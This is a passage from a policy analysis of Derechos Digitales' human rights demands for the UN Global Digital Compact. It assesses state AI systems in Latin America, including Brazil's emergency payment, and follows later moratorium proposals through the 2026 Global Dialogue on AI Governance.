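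According to Mantilla and Camacho, no human supervised the allocation. People the system wrongly excluded had no administrative appeal and had to go to court. Applicants also had to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means, even though mobile coverage was poor in some Indigenous communities and quilombola communities (founded by people who had escaped slavery). Souza knew the connectivity problem well from a 2023 study of internet access in the Amazon that he wrote with Paloma Lara-Castro.

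Paraguay's job portal, EmpleaPY, is smaller. It registered about 64,000 people and arranged more than 16,097 contacts between workers and employers in its first six months. Staff still decided whether a candidate matched a vacancy, so it was less automated than Brazil's system. But the government had not analysed the privacy risks beforehand, and the portal had no privacy policy.

There is strong evidence that governments often skip public debate and safeguards. Chile's Alerta Niñez gives children a risk score so that local offices can prioritise cases, and the only known consultation on it was interviews with five experts. Mantilla and Camacho found no public evidence of a completed external audit of any state AI system in the region.

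There is also good evidence that people depend on actors they know little about. Microsoft helped Brazil's employment service introduce AI under a 2020 agreement, and workers could not contest the profiles the system gave them. Colombian prosecutors use IBM software and have refused to explain how it works, citing the company's trade secrets.

The claim that use is increasing is harder to check. The Al Sur consortium counted 38 facial recognition initiatives from 2017 to 2019 and 45 new ones from 2021 to 2025. Mantilla and Camacho conclude that interest is clearly rising, but the second period is longer, so the average number per year fell, though governments kept adding systems.

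Not every system was harmful. PretorIA, which helps Colombia's Constitutional Court sort cases, makes no judicial decisions, and the researchers found no likely harm to privacy. They mainly criticized the court for publishing too little about it.

### The five demands

Souza asked for the Compact to:

- build on existing work, including the High Commissioner's call for a moratorium, or even a ban, on AI that cannot comply with human rights law;
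- stress states' duty to respect human rights when they develop and use AI, with transparency, non-discrimination and diversity throughout a system's life;
- reinforce technology companies' responsibility for human rights in their own processes;
- include human rights impact assessments and due diligence;
- support civil society participation in international, regional and national discussions.

The first demand refers to the Bachelet report that Souza praised in 2021. A moratorium lasts until a condition is met, whereas a ban applies to a use that no safeguard could make lawful. For facial recognition in public spaces, Mantilla and Camacho want a moratorium until the responsible authorities publicly demonstrate that the technology respects privacy and data protection. This puts the burden of proof on the government, so campaigners do not have to prove harm first.

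It is hard to decide which systems "cannot" comply, because a police force will usually say that its system can with the right safeguards. Souza did not say which body should decide.

The fourth demand covers two duties. A human rights impact assessment is a study of how a system may affect people's rights, done before anyone builds, buys or uses it. Due diligence is a company's continuing duty to find, prevent and account for harm from its activities. Souza cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the B-Tech Project, through which OHCHR explains what the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights mean for technology companies. The Human Rights Council endorsed those principles unanimously, but they are not a treaty and do not by themselves create legal duties for companies.

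Research also supported the last demand. Souza co-wrote a 2022 Derechos Digitales report on how Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay had consulted the public about their national AI strategies. In all four countries, businesses took part more than academia and civil society combined. Officials could not trace how the comments they received had changed the policy.

Souza closed by calling for rules requiring impact assessments before governments or companies develop, acquire or deploy AI. Developers can still change a system's purpose or data before they build it. A government can insist on access to technical information before it signs a contract, which might have prevented the dispute over IBM's secrets in Colombia. Before deployment, officials can test the finished system on the people who will have to use it.

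### Assessing Brazil's emergency payment

Auxílio Emergencial shows what such an assessment could change. Souza said regulation should respect the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality, the usual test for limiting a right. An assessor could apply them to the payment system as follows.

**Legality** requires a basis in law for the payment. Cross-checking databases also needs one, because people gave their information to different agencies for other purposes. A law that created the payment and required agencies to share the data needed to check eligibility would meet this part of the test if it also limited later uses of the data.

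**Necessity.** Checking the first day's 22 million registrations by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 3.7 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,800 people. Some automation was necessary to pay people within days. But the assessor has to consider each restriction separately. Software did not need to make the final decision on refusals, and applicants without a reliable phone connection could have confirmed their identity in person.

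To judge proportionality, the assessor would weigh the benefit of quickly giving people money for food during a pandemic against the intrusion into privacy and the harm to eligible people whom the system refused. A court case is a poor remedy for someone who needs food that week. The error rate is unknown, but one wrongful refusal for every hundred people paid would have affected 678,000 people.

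On these facts, the programme would probably pass with conditions. Software could approve the clear cases at once, while staff reviewed refusals and heard appeals. The programme would also need an offline way to confirm identity. The first payments could still have gone out on time, because the extra work involved only people the system was about to exclude.

Lawyers use the test mainly for interference with rights such as privacy, and it fits less well when the complaint is that the state failed to provide something. The assessor would also have to check for discrimination, for example by comparing refusal rates between regions and ethnic groups.

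### Delay and paperwork

Souza's proposal could delay useful systems. Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues (2025), in *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam*, a report from the regulatory consultancy Niubox, analysed 193 legislative initiatives in 13 Latin American countries. More than half were mainly about controls, obligations and restrictions. The foreword calls the instinct to restrict AI "tecnopánico" (techno-panic) and warns that it will keep AI from driving the region's development. The foreword presents El Salvador as an alternative, because its law favours innovation and its AI agency has a promotional role.

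The consultancy objects to control-first legislation in general, but its objection also applies to impact assessments. A compulsory six-month study would have made Auxílio Emergencial useless as emergency aid.

This is a good argument against giving every system the same long assessment. Colombia's 2025 directive on algorithmic transparency requires an impact analysis only for critical uses, such as allocating benefits, predicting crime or inferring emotions. An emergency programme could have a short assessment before launch and a fuller one afterwards. Delaying a system that doesn't work also does little harm. In the Mexican state of Guanajuato, software that predicts which pupils will leave school made staff more aware of the problem but did not reduce the number who left, according to Mantilla and Camacho.

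A more serious risk is that the rules produce only paperwork. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues warn that rules on ethics and human rights may become symbolic because institutions lack staff, technical resources and coordination. Derechos Digitales has found much the same. Chile's transparency council recommends that public bodies publish any human rights assessments they have made, but doesn't specify how to conduct one. Colombia's directive is binding within the public administration. In March 2026, Mantilla and Camacho reported that authorities in both countries were failing to comply with the requirements to publish information. The Colombian directive was only five months old, but its record suggests that making rules binding is not enough to ensure compliance.

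An assessment is more likely to matter if a bad or missing one has consequences. For AI in courts, Derechos Digitales wants a prohibition whenever the assessment is unfavourable. Buenos Aires offers a partial example. The city had processed the biometric data of more than 7.5 million people while looking for about 40,000 wanted people, and in 2022 a court suspended its facial recognition system. The suspension can't be lifted without an audit, and disputes over the developer's intellectual property have prevented one, so the system remains off.

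Legislators would first have to accept binding rules. Derechos Digitales reported in 2024 that pressure from large technology companies had made the mandatory rights assessments in Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, optional. The news organisation Aos Fatos later counted at least 83 visits by technology lobbyists to the congressional committee on the bill. The bill was still under debate in March 2026. By then, Peru was the only country in the region with a general AI law, according to Mantilla and Camacho, although the Niubox report also counts El Salvador.

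Even a binding law may have less force in a small market. In 2024 Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of personal data to train AI, and lifted the order after the company promised users a choice over whether their data was used this way. Colombia also has a data protection law modelled on Europe's, but Meta did not offer Colombians the same choice. This is a reason to seek international rules as well as national ones.

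### The Compact that states adopted

States adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Davies (2024) reported in Euronews that there was no vote. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, more than ten states had objected to the text beforehand, and Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact.

Most of Souza's demands have some counterpart in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. Its objectives include better international governance of AI and a digital space that respects human rights. Its first principle makes the inclusive participation of states and other stakeholders the "cornerstone" of the agreement. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* lists a commitment to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight in compliance with international law.

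The Compact also calls on technology companies to use human rights due diligence and impact assessments throughout a technology's life. This is close to Souza's fourth demand, but the call does not make assessments compulsory. He had also wanted laws requiring them, including before a government buys a system.

The largest omission is the moratorium. States had already gone further in March 2024, in a General Assembly resolution that more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The resolution called on states and others "to refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Neither the resolution nor the Compact is legally binding. Souza had asked only that the Compact support binding regulation, not that it be binding itself.

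It would be difficult to trace any of the wording to his statement because OHCHR and many others had submitted similar proposals. OHCHR's submission went further in one respect, asking for human rights to be the framework for every topic in the Compact.

### The 2026 Global Dialogue

The Compact also committed states to a regular discussion of AI. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* dates the resolution that established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to 26 August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, but cannot pass laws.

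Derechos Digitales began pressing its case before the meeting. At a consultation on 18 March, Lara-Castro (2026), in *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked for concrete results that would put into practice the repeated calls for moratoria and bans, for example on facial recognition at protests. She also mentioned calls to pause the expansion of data centres until companies disclose their effects on the environment and human rights, a subject Souza's statement does not cover.

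In May the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a group of 25 organisations that includes Derechos Digitales, asked the Dialogue to recommend which uses of AI to prohibit and to set standards for moratoria on high-risk systems. The coalition presented moratoria as a safeguard for countries still building the capacity to regulate, which partly answers the worry about weak institutions. It also wanted assessments before and after deployment, covering the general-purpose models on which companies build many applications. Souza had mentioned only prior assessments, which would miss harms that emerge in use.

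After the meeting, five civil society coalitions, including this one, published their joint priorities in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They proposed an open-ended list of uses for which a moratorium or prohibition would be appropriate, including biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, AI systems that enable lethal force, and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue to restate that human rights law determines which uses cannot be justified as legal, necessary or proportionate.

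A list makes the 2023 demand much easier to apply, though people will still disagree about borderline cases. Its effect also depends on what governments are willing to discuss. Forus, a network of civil society organisations, noted that the Dialogue excluded military uses of AI, so one of the most serious items on the list was largely outside its scope.

Derechos Digitales has also begun to address who should supply the evidence. Its co-executive director, Jamila Venturini, spoke at the Dialogue. Venturini and Meira (2026) later developed the organisation's position in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*. They support the UN's new scientific panel on AI, but argue that scientific consensus forms slowly and can miss harms that depend on local conditions. For instance, a data centre does more damage where water is already scarce.

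They therefore propose a permanent international mechanism for documenting harm from AI, with funding for the journalists, unions and community groups that often notice it first. Their plan would work partly through existing UN human rights bodies, which can already receive evidence and make recommendations. It would still take a national regulator or court to order a ministry to switch a system off.
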